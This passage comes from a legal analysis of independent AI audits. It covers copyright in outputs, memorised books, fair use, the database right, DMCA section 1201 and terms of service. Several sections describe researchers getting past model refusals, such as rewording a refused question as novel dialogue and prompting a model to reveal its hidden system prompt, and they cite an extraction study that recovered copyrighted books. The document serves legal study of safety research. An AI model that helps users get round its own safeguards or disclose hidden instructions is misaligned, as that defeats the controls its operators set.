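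This comparison has some force if the model's answers are valuations. Someone who bought a model's risk scores for 10,000 loan applicants, adjusted them by a formula and sold them to banks would be in much the same position as the coin dealer. A bias auditor might use the same scores to calculate the gap between two groups' averages, but no bank could use that gap to assess an applicant, because it measures the model. In *NYMEX*, the court also weakened the *Red Book* precedent by suggesting that the 1994 court had not needed to decide whether each individual valuation was an original creation.

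Hughes thinks *Feist* was wrong to say that people only discover facts. In his view, a credit rating begins as somebody's opinion and becomes a fact when lenders accept it, much as paper becomes money because people treat it as money. He worries that without copyright, people might stop producing such ratings. Even on his view, a developer gains little control over audit findings. He distinguishes ratings from the details of a story, which are true only within the story. A refusal rate is more like a rating, because it is true outside the transcripts. If anyone created it, the auditor did, so a law that rewarded people for creating facts would reward the auditor.

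### Memorised books in the record

Full transcripts are riskier to publish than scores because they can contain text that a model has memorised. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured how much memorised text models can produce in *Extracting books from production language models*. In August and September 2025, they tried to extract 13 books, 11 of them still in copyright in the United States, from four commercial models. They counted only long passages that matched a book nearly word for word and in the right order.

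| Model | Share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

These are the best single runs, and the settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank the developers. Most of the team's attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 reproduced text only after the researchers got past the models' refusals, but the other two did so when asked directly. No model's output matched a novel published after the companies had finished collecting training data. All four models are now old, and the results don't show how newer ones behave.

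An auditor who runs this kind of test ends up with most of a novel on a university computer. An auditor with another purpose can also collect protected text by accident, as the invented team did with its four songs. Ahmed and colleagues published word-by-word comparisons for two books in the public domain, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. For the books in copyright, they printed a couple of short excerpts and otherwise reported measurements.

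This protects the novelists but makes the results harder to check. Other researchers can repeat the test only while the model remains available, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in its developer's chat service by the end of November 2025. Sharing the records privately would help, though it would create more copies.

### Fair use of whole transcripts

In the United States, an auditor who wants to publish copyrighted text can rely on fair use, a defence in section 107 of the Copyright Act. Courts decide each case by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount taken and the effect on the original's market. No court appears to have ruled on a published audit transcript. The invented team needs the defence for six transcripts that reproduce the developer's system prompt and four that contain most of a song.

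**Purpose.** The statute lists research and criticism as examples of fair use, and courts ask whether the new use has a different purpose from the original. The *Seinfeld* quiz failed because it offered fans more of the same entertainment. A company writes a system prompt to direct its model, whereas the team would print it to show readers the model's instructions, so this factor should favour the team. Printing the songs would also serve a different purpose, as evidence that the model had memorised them. Such evidence can matter a great deal. Ahmed and colleagues note that in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, two American rulings on training models with books, both judges remarked on the lack of compelling evidence that the models could reproduce the authors' books. But showing memorisation doesn't always require printing the full text.

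**Nature of the work.** Courts allow more copying from factual works than from fiction or songs. A system prompt is closer to a manual than to a novel, which helps the team. The developer would reply that it never published the prompt. In *Harper & Row v. Nation* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had printed about 300 words of Gerald Ford's memoirs shortly before their publication. Congress later amended section 107 so that a work can qualify for fair use even if it is unpublished, though its unpublished status still counts against the user.

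**Amount.** The team may copy as much as its purpose reasonably requires. If it finds that the system prompt instructs the chatbot to deny being an AI, it can quote that line. If it finds that the prompt contains nothing about suicide, readers need the whole text to check. If it finds that the model reproduced most of a song, it has no comparable reason to print those lyrics, and could give the opening line and the percentage reproduced.

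**Market.** This factor concerns sales lost when people use the copy instead of the original. Developers don't normally sell their system prompts, and harm from embarrassment doesn't count, just as a playwright can't recover ticket sales lost to a harsh review. A developer could argue that a rival might use the prompt to build a competing chatbot, but it would need to show that the wording itself had a market. The songs have a market, since publishers license lyrics to websites. The Second Circuit protected even the market for *Seinfeld* quiz books, which the producers had shown little interest in entering.

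On balance, the team has a good case for quoting parts of the system prompt, and a reasonable one for printing all of it when the finding depends on the whole. Its case for publishing the four songs is poor, and an auditor would have a worse case for publishing several chapters of a recent novel. Keeping those chapters in a private research file is much easier to defend, because nobody can read them there instead of buying the book. Asking the developer for permission first does not harm the team's case, even if the developer says no.

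A university team also has some protection if it wrongly concludes that its copying is fair use. Owners of registered works can claim statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement without proving any loss. But courts must waive these damages for employees of non-profit universities who copied a work as part of their jobs and reasonably believed that the copying was fair use. The waiver refers to making copies, so it may not cover publishing them.

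European law has no general fair-use defence. EU countries may allow quotation for purposes such as criticism or review, but only from works already lawfully available to the public. This makes it hard to quote even part of a hidden system prompt, but auditors can describe its instructions in their own words.

### The European database right

The European Union's Database Directive of 1996 can protect collections of facts that *Feist* left free to copy. A company that invests substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database can stop others from taking all or a substantial part of them, even if the contents are not original. The right lasts 15 years. Rural would have had a much better chance under this rule. A developer might hope to use it against an auditor who collects 20,000 answers.

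*British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004) makes this difficult. The Board organised British racing and spent about £4 million a year on a database of horses, jockeys and races. It sued William Hill, a bookmaker, for publishing race times and runners' names on its website. The EU's Court of Justice held that investment in "obtaining" data means the cost of finding and collecting existing material, not the cost of creating it. The Board itself had decided which horses would run in each race, so its spending on those lists counted as creating data, and it lost.

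The database directive rewards the collection of existing data, but the billions a developer spends on chips and training help to produce new text. A developer that says its model creates each answer therefore undermines its claim to the database right. If it says instead that the answers are data it has collected, it gives up the argument that they are creations.

The developer could point to its spending on checking and presentation, which the court accepted as separate grounds for protection. The Board made the same argument, but it failed because its checks were part of deciding who would run. Safety filters that check an answer while the model is producing it likewise seem to be part of producing the answer.

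The database is also hard to identify. The directive covers collections of independent items that a user can reach one by one. A developer's stored logs of conversations might qualify, but an auditor who sends prompts takes nothing from the logs. The model's weights are numbers, and no answer is stored among them as a separate item that a user could retrieve. A developer that nevertheless called its model a database of texts would help the authors who are suing it. The Munich court that ruled for GEMA, the songwriters' society, has already held that memorised lyrics inside a model can be infringing copies.

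Most American developers face a further obstacle, because the right belongs to makers based in the EU. A European subsidiary could claim the right only if the subsidiary itself had made the investment. Britain kept its own version of the right after leaving the EU, and that version also distinguishes between obtaining data and creating it.

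## Does the law against bypassing access controls apply to testing a model?

Testing a model through prompts probably doesn't violate the American ban on bypassing access controls, even when the tester words some prompts to get past refusals. The US Copyright Office reached that view in 2024, though no court appears to have ruled on the question. The law is less clear on prompts that make a model reveal its hidden instructions, and two federal agencies disagree about them.

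### A ban on getting in

The ban on bypassing access controls is in section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998 to help copyright owners protect digital works. Unlike ordinary copyright, which restricts what people do with a work, such as copying it, section 1201 restricts how they get access to it. Someone who breaks the encryption on a film can therefore violate the section without selling or sharing a copy.

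The section can therefore block access to material that anyone is free to use. Suppose a hospital scanner keeps a log of its faults. Under *Feist* nobody owns those facts, but a technician who bypasses a password to read them may also gain access to the manufacturer's copyrighted software. DOTmed, a trade publication for medical equipment, explains that the ban applies even where the use would not infringe copyright, unless the government has granted an exemption. A chatbot's developer could make a similar argument because it owns the software, even though its answers belong to nobody.

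A copyright owner who wins can recover $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving any loss. Circumvention is a crime only if the person acts wilfully and for financial gain. The section also bans supplying others with tools made mainly for circumvention.

To win, a developer would have to show that an effective access control protected a copyrighted work and that the tester circumvented the control without permission. Under the statute, a control is effective if, in its ordinary operation, it "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment" to gain access to the work. A password is the standard example. Circumvention includes decrypting a work and avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the control.

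### Which work is behind the barrier?

Section 1201 protects only copyrighted works, so a developer invoking it would have to rely mainly on the copyright in its software. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) covers a request to exempt AI research from the ban. In it, the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, noted that a chatbot usually combines several programs, which run the interface, add text to prompts, filter inputs and outputs, and count each customer's usage. She thought copyright probably protected at least some of them.

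She was much less sure that a refusal keeps anyone out of those programs. It is unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights, and a customer may never reach them anyway, since other programs pass messages between the customer and the model. The bodies that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs argued that a user who gets past a refusal gains no further access to the underlying software. This argument is hard to rebut, because a chatbot that declines a question about self-harm has already run its interface and filters, and a user who rewords the question gets only a different answer.

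The argument is weaker when the answer contains text that somebody owns, such as a system prompt or part of a memorised novel. But the developer doesn't own the novel's copyright, and the statute describes a control that gives access with the copyright owner's authority. A publisher that never agreed to the book's use in training would struggle to claim the developer's refusals as its own access control.

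### Must the bypass lead to infringement?

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether section 1201 applies when someone who bypasses a control has no infringing purpose. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a maker of garage door openers sued a rival that sold a cheaper remote control. Chamberlain's openers contained software that changed the radio signal after each use so that a burglar couldn't record and replay it. Skylink's remote opened the doors without following that sequence.

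The Federal Circuit, an appeals court that mainly hears patent cases, ruled for Skylink because homeowners who had bought an opener were entitled to use its software, and opening their own garages infringed no copyright. The court held that the law applies only when the access is reasonably related to a right that copyright protects. Otherwise, it reasoned, a manufacturer could put a small program and a simple lock in any product and sue anyone who sold compatible parts.

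The Ninth Circuit rejected this limit in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). MDY sold a program that played the online game *World of Warcraft* automatically. Blizzard, the game's publisher, used software called Warden to detect such programs and disconnect the players using them. MDY designed its program to evade Warden. The court held that players who used the program broke their contracts with Blizzard but did not infringe its copyright. It still held MDY liable under section 1201, because it found nothing in the text of the access ban that required infringement.

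Under *Chamberlain*, most claims against model testers would fail, because storing and counting answers that nobody owns doesn't infringe copyright. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are based in California, where federal courts must follow *MDY*. The Ninth Circuit also left open whether fair use is a defence to a section 1201 claim, so researchers can't assume that a lawful purpose will protect them.

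Developers can draw a further argument from *MDY*. The court found that Warden controlled access to the live game world, which existed only while a player was connected to Blizzard's server, but not to the game's code, images and sounds, because players had those on their own computers. A chatbot conversation likewise depends on the developer's server, and a safety filter that monitors a conversation and cuts it off works somewhat like Warden. The comparison fails because people at Blizzard had designed the live world's creatures and landscapes, so copyright protected it, whereas most chatbot answers have no human author.

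European law is closer to *Chamberlain*. In *Nintendo v PC Box* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice said that the ban on circumvention covers only measures that block acts requiring the copyright owner's permission, such as copying. Software comes under a separate directive, which forbids dealing in tools for removing software protections but doesn't forbid removing them. Britain has kept a similar distinction.

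### The request to exempt AI research

Congress expected that section 1201 would sometimes block lawful uses, so the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular classes of works every three years, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights. According to the Library of Congress' *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024), supporters of an exemption must show that the ban on circumvention will more likely than not harm noninfringing uses during the next three years.

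In 2023 Jonathan Weiss, an individual, petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI models. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy, which represent security researchers and technology firms, wanted it to cover research into other harmful outputs as well, under the name "AI trustworthiness research". Academics from MIT, Princeton and Stanford joined them. Senator Mark Warner and the Justice Department's computer crime section wrote in support of such research.

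An association of app developers, the two disc-encryption bodies, and a coalition of film, music, news and video game companies opposed the exemption. No leading AI developer filed an objection. The opponents said that the exemption was broad enough to cover DVD players and televisions with AI features, and that Congress should settle such a new subject. Their best argument was that the supporters had not identified any access control that researchers needed to circumvent. The AI companies' terms of service stopped the research, and a copyright exemption can't release anyone from a contract.

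The supporters had some evidence of deterrence, but little of it concerned section 1201. One team had left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of its main study of how to get around refusals, partly because repeated failed attempts led to account suspensions. The artist whom Midjourney had banned, however, opened two more accounts and finished his project. HPC and Joint Academic Researchers (2024), a letter from the Hacking Policy Council and the academics, argued that the number of signatures on the open letter for a safe harbour showed that legal uncertainty was discouraging research.

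The Register replied that the Ernie team had never said it would have bypassed the controls if the law had allowed it. She also saw no sign that Midjourney had threatened the artist with a section 1201 claim. Longpre and colleagues had listed section 1201 among researchers' legal risks but gave no example of a project abandoned because of it. The Register accepted that supporters can prove deterrence without a threatened lawsuit, but she gave weight to the lack of any concrete example because she doubted that a claim against such research would succeed.

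### Accounts, rate limits and refusals

The Register concluded that the techniques researchers used against three barriers they had described probably fell outside section 1201. Her analysis covers only services a company runs on its own machines, because the supporters had little evidence about anything else.

**Accounts.** A login system is a classic access control, and a researcher who hacked into one could violate the section. But a researcher who logs in with a valid password and then breaks the terms of service has not bypassed the login. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a New York judge reached this result even though the defendant used a password issued to somebody else. Most trial courts agree, according to the Register, and a California court required some manipulation of the control itself in *iSpot.tv v. Teyfukova* (2023). But in *Actuate v. IBM* (2010), another California judge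 allowed a claim over the unauthorised sharing of passwords to proceed. The Register applied the majority rule to researchers who open a new account after a ban, but said she did not approve of the practice.

**Rate limits.** Developers limit how many prompts a customer can send in a given time. A rate limit requires people to wait, whereas the statute describes a control that requires them to supply something, such as a password. A researcher who spaces out requests is complying with the limit, and OpenAI's documentation explains how to do this. Some researchers instead send requests from several internet addresses. The Register thought this probably wasn't circumvention either, and cited *CouponCabin v. Savings.com* (2016), in which a website had blocked traffic from certain providers. The defendants could still reach the site through other providers, so the block did not effectively control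 access.

**Refusals.** Developers prevent unwanted answers by training the model to decline, giving it hidden instructions, and running separate filters on prompts and answers. The Register found that none of these requires a user to supply a key or complete a process to get in. Almost any prompt is acceptable, and a nearly infinite variety of prompts produce an answer. Someone who rewords a refused question may defeat the safeguard's purpose, but the system handles the new prompt like any other.

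The Register also relied on evidence that these safeguards often fail. In one study, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even though the researchers used no special technique. Since courts have protected encryption that a teenager could break, this seems less persuasive than her observation about how the safeguards work. That observation fits *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a printer cartridge case in which the Sixth Circuit said that a lock on a house's back door does not control access if the front door has no lock. A chatbot's software is similarly open to anyone who asks an ordinary question.

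A federal judge in New York reached a similar conclusion in December 2025, dismissing a section 1201 claim that the publisher Ziff Davis had brought against OpenAI. Ziff Davis had put a file on its websites to ask automated programs not to collect their pages, and OpenAI had allegedly ignored it. The judge compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign. A usage policy that forbids certain prompts is likewise a request, though a filter that blocks them is more than that.

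### Hidden system prompts

The Register must consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, before making her recommendations. In *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024), NTIA agreed with her about accounts and rate limits. It warned that under a contrary rule, anyone who opens a new account after being suspended from an online service could be violating section 1201.

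But NTIA thought that getting past a refusal could sometimes count as circumvention. Its example was a model trained not to reveal its system prompt. In ordinary operation, this safeguard keeps users from reading the system prompt. In NTIA's view, a researcher who words a request so that the model prints it anyway has bypassed an access control.

NTIA's example does involve a protected work, at least if a person wrote the system prompt. The Register still rejected it because the researcher only sends a prompt. The statute's wording gives the Register some support. It describes a control that people pass by supplying information or completing a process with the owner's authority, and a chatbot that always refuses to show its instructions gives users no authorised way to see them. A developer could answer that a barrier with no authorised way through controls access more completely than a lock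 does. A court could reasonably choose either reading, and the Register's opinion would not bind it.

### Why the Register refused

The Register considered the research valuable and probably lawful, but she refused an exemption because, in her view, section 1201 did not cause the researchers' difficulties. If the ban disappeared, the developer could still close their accounts, change the model halfway through a study or withhold information about it. She quoted the supporters' own evidence, in which Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that legal protection alone does not prevent suspensions.

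She also worried that an exemption might do harm by implying that similar testing outside its terms was illegal. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson, a senior lawyer at the Office, as saying that the proposed research "simply is not within the scope of 1201". The Librarian adopted all of the Register's recommendations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

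Researchers therefore did not get the exemption, but they can cite the Register's detailed opinion in court. An exemption would have protected them more firmly, because a judge can disagree with an opinion. The Register also qualified several of her conclusions by referring to the limited evidence before her, so a developer with better evidence about how its safeguards work might persuade a court to reach different conclusions.

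### The exemption for security research

An existing exemption for good-faith security research allows people to bypass controls on computer programs to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability. They must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety. They must also work either on a device they have lawfully acquired or with permission from the computer's owner or operator.

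That last condition excludes most independent audits of commercial chatbots. A researcher who buys a household robot with a built-in model can test the robot's software for security flaws, but a chatbot runs on the developer's computers, and a developer whose terms forbid the testing has presumably not given permission. If the developer does agree, the researcher hardly needs the exemption, since bypassing a control with the copyright owner's authority isn't circumvention.

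The subject of the research matters too. The Justice Department's computer crime section thought the exemption covered many studies of AI models' security but might not cover research into bias and other harmful outputs. NTIA suggested reading "security flaw or vulnerability" to include some of these problems. The Register declined, partly because nobody had formally asked to expand the exemption. She added that this reading would achieve little while researchers still needed the operator's permission.

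NTIA had proposed a new exemption without the permission requirement. The Register said she would have serious reservations about letting people bypass controls on computers they have no right to use, where heavy use of a model could impose real costs on the company. This objection would remain even if a future petition had better evidence that the law deters research.

### The 2027 round

The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) describes a notice of 28 October 2026 that groups the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Supporters and neutral commenters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March 2027.

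The Office's summary describes only one of the ten classes, on repairing software-controlled devices, so it does not show whether another covers AI research. The deadline for new petitions passed on 24 August 2026. If nobody had requested an AI research exemption by then, the next regular opportunity would be the round for 2030.

The U.S. Register of Copyrights intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which opponents have challenged and the Copyright Office will examine again. The Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* includes the exemption for good-faith security research, so that exemption should continue on its present terms.

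Anyone who asks again for an AI exemption will need evidence that section 1201 itself deters research. A project that a university's lawyers stopped because of the section would help, as would a developer's letter threatening to sue under it. In *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, a 2025 lawsuit mainly about computer misuse and trade secrets, one medical AI company also brought a section 1201 claim against another over prompts. The case shows that companies are willing to bring such claims, but Pathway was a competitor rather than a safety researcher.

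### The invented team's reworded prompts

The hypothetical team logged in with its own account and reworded some prompts as dialogue for a novel. Under the Register's analysis, neither step is circumvention. The developer would have to persuade a court that its refusals are access controls, that rewording a question bypasses them, and that they protect a copyrighted work. For most of the transcripts, the claim should fail on the last point alone.

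The team faces more risk over the six transcripts in which the model output its system prompt. The risk depends on how the team obtained that text. If the model output it in reply to an ordinary question, the team didn't bypass an access control. If the team worded a request to overcome the model's refusal to reveal its instructions, its conduct would match NTIA's example, and in California the developer wouldn't need to prove infringement.

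The damages would depend on how many acts of circumvention the court counted. Six acts would cost between $1,200 and $15,000. If the team had reworded 2,000 prompts and the court treated each as a separate act, the range would be $400,000 to $5 million. A court must waive damages against a non-profit educational institution that proves it did not know, and had no reason to believe, that it was breaking the law. The university could cite the Register's recommendation to show this, though the developer would reply that NTIA had publicly warned about system prompts.

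Blacking out the system prompt before publication would help the team against an ordinary copyright claim but not against a circumvention claim, because any circumvention took place when the team obtained the text.

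## Can terms of service forbid what copyright leaves free?

Developers can probably use a contract to stop customers bypassing a model's safeguards. It is much less certain that they can control what customers do with answers nobody owns, and US courts disagree. Developers rarely need to go to court, though, because they can stop a study by closing the researcher's account.

A developer doesn't have to own a model's outputs to sue over its terms of service, because it is enforcing the user's promise. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined 86 generative AI tools and found that all of them had terms. The overwhelming majority let the provider, but not the user, change the terms at any time, so the rules may change during an audit that lasts several months.

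### What the terms forbid

Individual ChatGPT users accept OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), while teams that buy API access accept a separate services agreement. The table uses the May 2025 version of that agreement, which OpenAI replaced in January 2026. The replacement has the same liability cap and much the same grounds for suspension, according to *OpenAI Business Terms*, a record kept by the tracking site ConductAtlas. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover its chatbot, Claude, and the last column gives Google's general terms of May 2024.

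| Clause | ChatGPT (January 2026) | OpenAI API (May 2025) | Claude for individuals (October 2025) | Google services (May 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing safeguards | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned, with jailbreaking and adversarial prompting named |
| Automated extraction | Banned | Allowed only by the means the service provides | Banned without an API key or permission | Banned where a page's machine-readable instructions disallow it |
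| Training models on outputs | Banned if the model competes with OpenAI | Banned if it competes, except for classifiers kept private | Banned for competing products; unclear for other models | Banned for machine-learning models generally |
| Benchmarking | No clause | No clause | No clause | No clause |
| Research exception | None | None | None | Google's own safety and bug testing programmes |

xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025 resembles Google's terms on safeguards. It told users not to get around them unless they belonged to an official red team (a group that attacks a system to find its faults) or had xAI's blessing. Anthropic's usage policy likewise allows jailbreaking only with its authorisation. These exceptions cover people whom the developer has approved, so they do nothing for an independent researcher.

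The lack of benchmarking clauses helps auditors. Some database companies have long forbidden customers to publish speed tests of their products. Google Cloud's terms for business customers have allowed publication if the customer gives enough detail for others to repeat the test and lets Google test the customer's own public products.

Some less obvious terms affect particular kinds of study. OpenAI requires accurate information at registration, so a journalist who uses a false birth date to register as a teenager breaches the terms. It also forbids users to present outputs as human writing, which rules out experiments that hide from participants that they are talking to a chatbot. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) forbid distributing ChatGPT's spoken answers as a standalone recording, so someone who tests the voice feature could describe a cruel tone of voice but couldn't post the clip as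 evidence.

### What a breach claim needs

To win damages, a developer would have to show that the researcher agreed to the terms, broke them and caused a loss.

Agreement to terms of service is usually easy to prove. American courts enforce terms against people who clicked "I agree" without reading them. Newman and Sawicki cite a study in which only 0.2% of internet users opened the linked terms. The hypothetical team had to accept the terms to get its account.

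It may be less clear who agreed to the terms. OpenAI requires anyone who signs up on behalf of an organisation to have authority to bind it, which a doctoral student may not have. If the university is the customer, it takes on the risk for everyone working on the project. xAI's enterprise terms (2025), for example, make the customer responsible for what its employees and contractors do with the service.

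The team probably broke the terms. The Register of Copyrights thought that rewording a refused question was not circumvention, but a contract need not follow the statute's definition. OpenAI forbids API customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", and disguising a question about self-harm as dialogue for a novel fits those words well. Asking for the hidden system prompt might also breach the ban on reverse engineering, which covers attempts to discover the service's "underlying components". But sending 20,000 prompts through the API did not breach the rules on automated extraction, because the API exists so that programs can send prompts.

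Loss is harder to prove. The team paid for its prompts, so answering them cost the developer little or nothing overall. The developer would care more about the damage to its reputation when the team published. A California federal judge rejected a claim for a similar kind of loss in *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* (2024). The Center, the non-profit that also ran the tests with imaginary teenagers, had published critical reports about X, formerly Twitter. X alleged that the Center had collected posts in breach of its terms and that advertisers had then left, costing it tens of millions of dollars. The judge held that X could not use a contract claim to recover losses caused by advertisers' reactions to the reports, and X appealed. X had not sued for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false.

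OpenAI's API agreement bars most claims for lost profits, but not those arising from a customer's breach of the usage restrictions. A second clause limits each side's total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A research team that had spent $2,000 in that period could owe at most $2,000, unless the developer showed "willful misconduct", which removes the limit. A developer would argue that deliberately getting past refusals is willful misconduct. Individual users have less protection, because the caps in the consumer terms limit only what the company owes. Anthropic's consumer terms also require users to pay the company's losses and legal fees if they breach the terms.

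A developer could instead ask a court for an injunction to stop the testing. OpenAI's terms require arbitration for most disputes but let either side go to court for an order against misuse of the service. Arbitration is private and rarely produces a published precedent. Newman and Sawicki found arbitration clauses in 51% of the terms they studied and worry that such clauses will slow the development of the law. Individual ChatGPT users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account.

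Henderson and Lemley found that, as of 2025, no company that makes AI models had sought damages or an injunction under these terms. They suspected that the companies doubted they would win. They didn't think cost was the reason, because the companies are among the largest in the world and could afford lawyers.

### Account closure

A developer can close a researcher's account without proving any of this. A commercial model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can cut off access, and a researcher who objects has to sue.

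OpenAI may suspend a ChatGPT user if it "determines" that the user broke the terms or could cause harm to anyone, including OpenAI. Anthropic reserves the right to suspend an individual's access at any time without notice or liability. A researcher would gain little from a lawsuit even if they won, because Anthropic limits damages to the greater of $100 and six months' payments, and OpenAI to the greater of $100 and 12 months' payments. Both companies accept appeals but decide them internally.

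API customers have somewhat better terms. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI may suspend them only if the law requires it, if they have broken the agreement or a policy, or in what it calls a security emergency. It must make reasonable efforts to warn them first and to restore access promptly once they have fixed the problem. A team that broke the terms by testing the safeguards would have to give up that part of the study to fix the problem. If the agreement ends, OpenAI normally deletes the customer's prompts and outputs within 30 days, so researchers need their own copies from the start.

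Longpre and colleagues documented several closures, and users have also received threats. In September 2024, OpenAI emailed warnings to people who had asked its o1 model about its hidden reasoning traces, according to Ars Technica. The email told users to stop or risk losing access to the model, a penalty OpenAI could impose without a lawsuit. Marco Figueroa, who ran Mozilla programmes that pay people for finding flaws in AI systems, said he had received one.

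### Does copyright law override the contract?

Contract law in the United States is state law, and federal law overrides, or "preempts", state law when the two conflict. Section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. A court asks whether the material is of a kind that copyright covers, and whether the state claim protects the same thing as copyright, such as control over copying. The dispute is over whether a promise not to copy is equivalent to copyright.

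In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, enforced a licence restricting the use of data that it assumed copyright did not protect under *Feist*. ProCD had spent more than $10 million combining over 3,000 telephone directories into a database on CD-ROM. It charged households less than businesses, and the licence in the cheaper package forbade commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought that package and sold access to the listings online. The court reasoned that copyright binds everyone, whereas a contract binds only the people who made it, so the licence would not bind someone who found a ProCD disc in the street.

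The Second Circuit took a different view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website where users transcribe song lyrics. It suspected that Google was copying its transcriptions, so it hid a code in their apostrophes, and the code appeared in Google's search results. Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms, which forbade commercial copying. The court dismissed the claim because it was in substance a copyright claim. The order is not binding precedent, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

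*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) is closer to a dispute over AI outputs, because X wanted to control posts whose copyright belonged to its users. Bright Data collects public web pages and sells the data. X's terms forbade this. Judge William Alsup, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, ruled that X could not use state law to control the copying of material that belonged to other people or to nobody. In his view, such control would give X a "private copyright system" in conflict with the one Congress created. He relied on that general conflict with federal law rather than on section 301. He also dismissed X's claims about access to its computers, because X had not plausibly alleged that Bright Data's requests had harmed them.

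OpenAI's terms specify California law and San Francisco courts for most American users. Alsup's decision helps researchers there, but other judges don't have to follow it, and the Ninth Circuit has not settled the question for terms like these.

Section 301 applies to "works of authorship", and a chatbot's answer has no human author. A developer could therefore argue, as ProCD and Genius could not, that the section doesn't cover the answer and that states are free to enforce promises about it. The *ProCD* court gave a good reason to reject this argument. It explained that section 301 covers all works of the types listed in the Act, even those too unoriginal for protection, because otherwise states could protect what Congress had left free. Text is one of those types. Alsup's reasoning would also apply to machine-written text, since it doesn't depend on section 301.

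Even a broad reading of preemption would not free the team from every term. Henderson and Lemley apply preemption mainly to restrictions on copying, such as a ban on training another model with the outputs. A promise not to bypass safeguards governs how customers use the developer's computers, and copyright gives nobody a comparable right, so that promise would probably survive even under *ML Genius*. The team therefore has a better defence for using the answers than for bypassing safeguards to get some of them.

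### The "quasi-copyright" objection

Henderson and Lemley argue that restrictions on outputs "create quasi-copyright ownership where none should exist". A developer has no copyright in the outputs, and its terms assign any rights it might have to the customer, but the same terms restrict what the customer may do with the outputs. If courts enforce those restrictions, the developer gets much of the control that copyright would give it. The limits on copyright, such as fair use, don't automatically apply to a contract, and a contract need not expire after a fixed number of years.

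In *ProCD*, the Seventh Circuit gave the best reply, which is that customers can refuse the terms and people who never agreed to them aren't bound. Henderson and Lemley accept that the terms don't follow an output once somebody posts it online. A company that had never dealt with the developer could collect posted answers and train a rival model on them. If the developer had a copyright in the answers, it could sue that company.

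This makes the restrictions weaker than copyright, but that doesn't help researchers who need fresh answers. OpenAI and Anthropic both treat use of their services as agreement to the terms, so people who want to put their own questions to ChatGPT or Claude can't easily avoid them. The terms restrict these researchers almost as much as copyright would. Researchers who work only with published transcripts and never used the developer's service could rescore the invented team's 200 transcripts, or train a classifier on them, without breaking any promise to the developer. This is another reason for auditors to publish their transcripts.

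Henderson and Lemley have mixed feelings about their own conclusion. They see the bans on competition as harmful, but some other terms forbid conduct most people would want stopped, such as making sexual images of someone without consent. If courts refused to enforce these terms, developers would have fewer ways to prevent abuse. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures separate good uses of AI from bad ones than leave the choice to companies. A company's ban on bypassing safeguards applies equally to a self-harm audit and a harassment campaign, while a statute could treat them differently.

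### Contracts in Europe

European law is less helpful to researchers. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same bans on automated extraction, bypassing safeguards and building competing models. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the airline sued a Dutch price-comparison site for copying flight data from its website against its terms. The EU's Court of Justice held that if neither copyright nor the database right protects a collection of data, the Database Directive does not limit what its maker can forbid by contract, though national law may.

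Oddly, researchers can have stronger rights over material that somebody owns than over material that nobody owns. A 2019 EU directive lets universities copy works they have lawful access to for computer analysis in scientific research, and it makes contract terms to the contrary unenforceable. British law has a similar rule for non-commercial research. Counting refusals in 20,000 stored answers is that kind of analysis. If the answers are protected in Britain as computer-generated works, a researcher there could rely on the exception to defeat a term against copying them, but if nobody owns the answers, the exception does not apply. The exception does not permit the researcher to bypass safeguards in either case.

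### Clauses that could silence an audit

The Consumer Review Fairness Act, a US federal law of 2016, voids standard-form contract terms that forbid or penalise reviews. Congress passed it after businesses tried to fine customers for complaining online. The Act covers a "performance assessment" of a product or service, a phrase that fairly describes an audit.

None of the terms in the table openly forbids criticism, but two clauses come close. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". An accurate report that Claude gives dangerous advice could expose Anthropic to reputational harm. If Anthropic used the clause against an individual who had published such a report, the Act should make the clause void to that extent.

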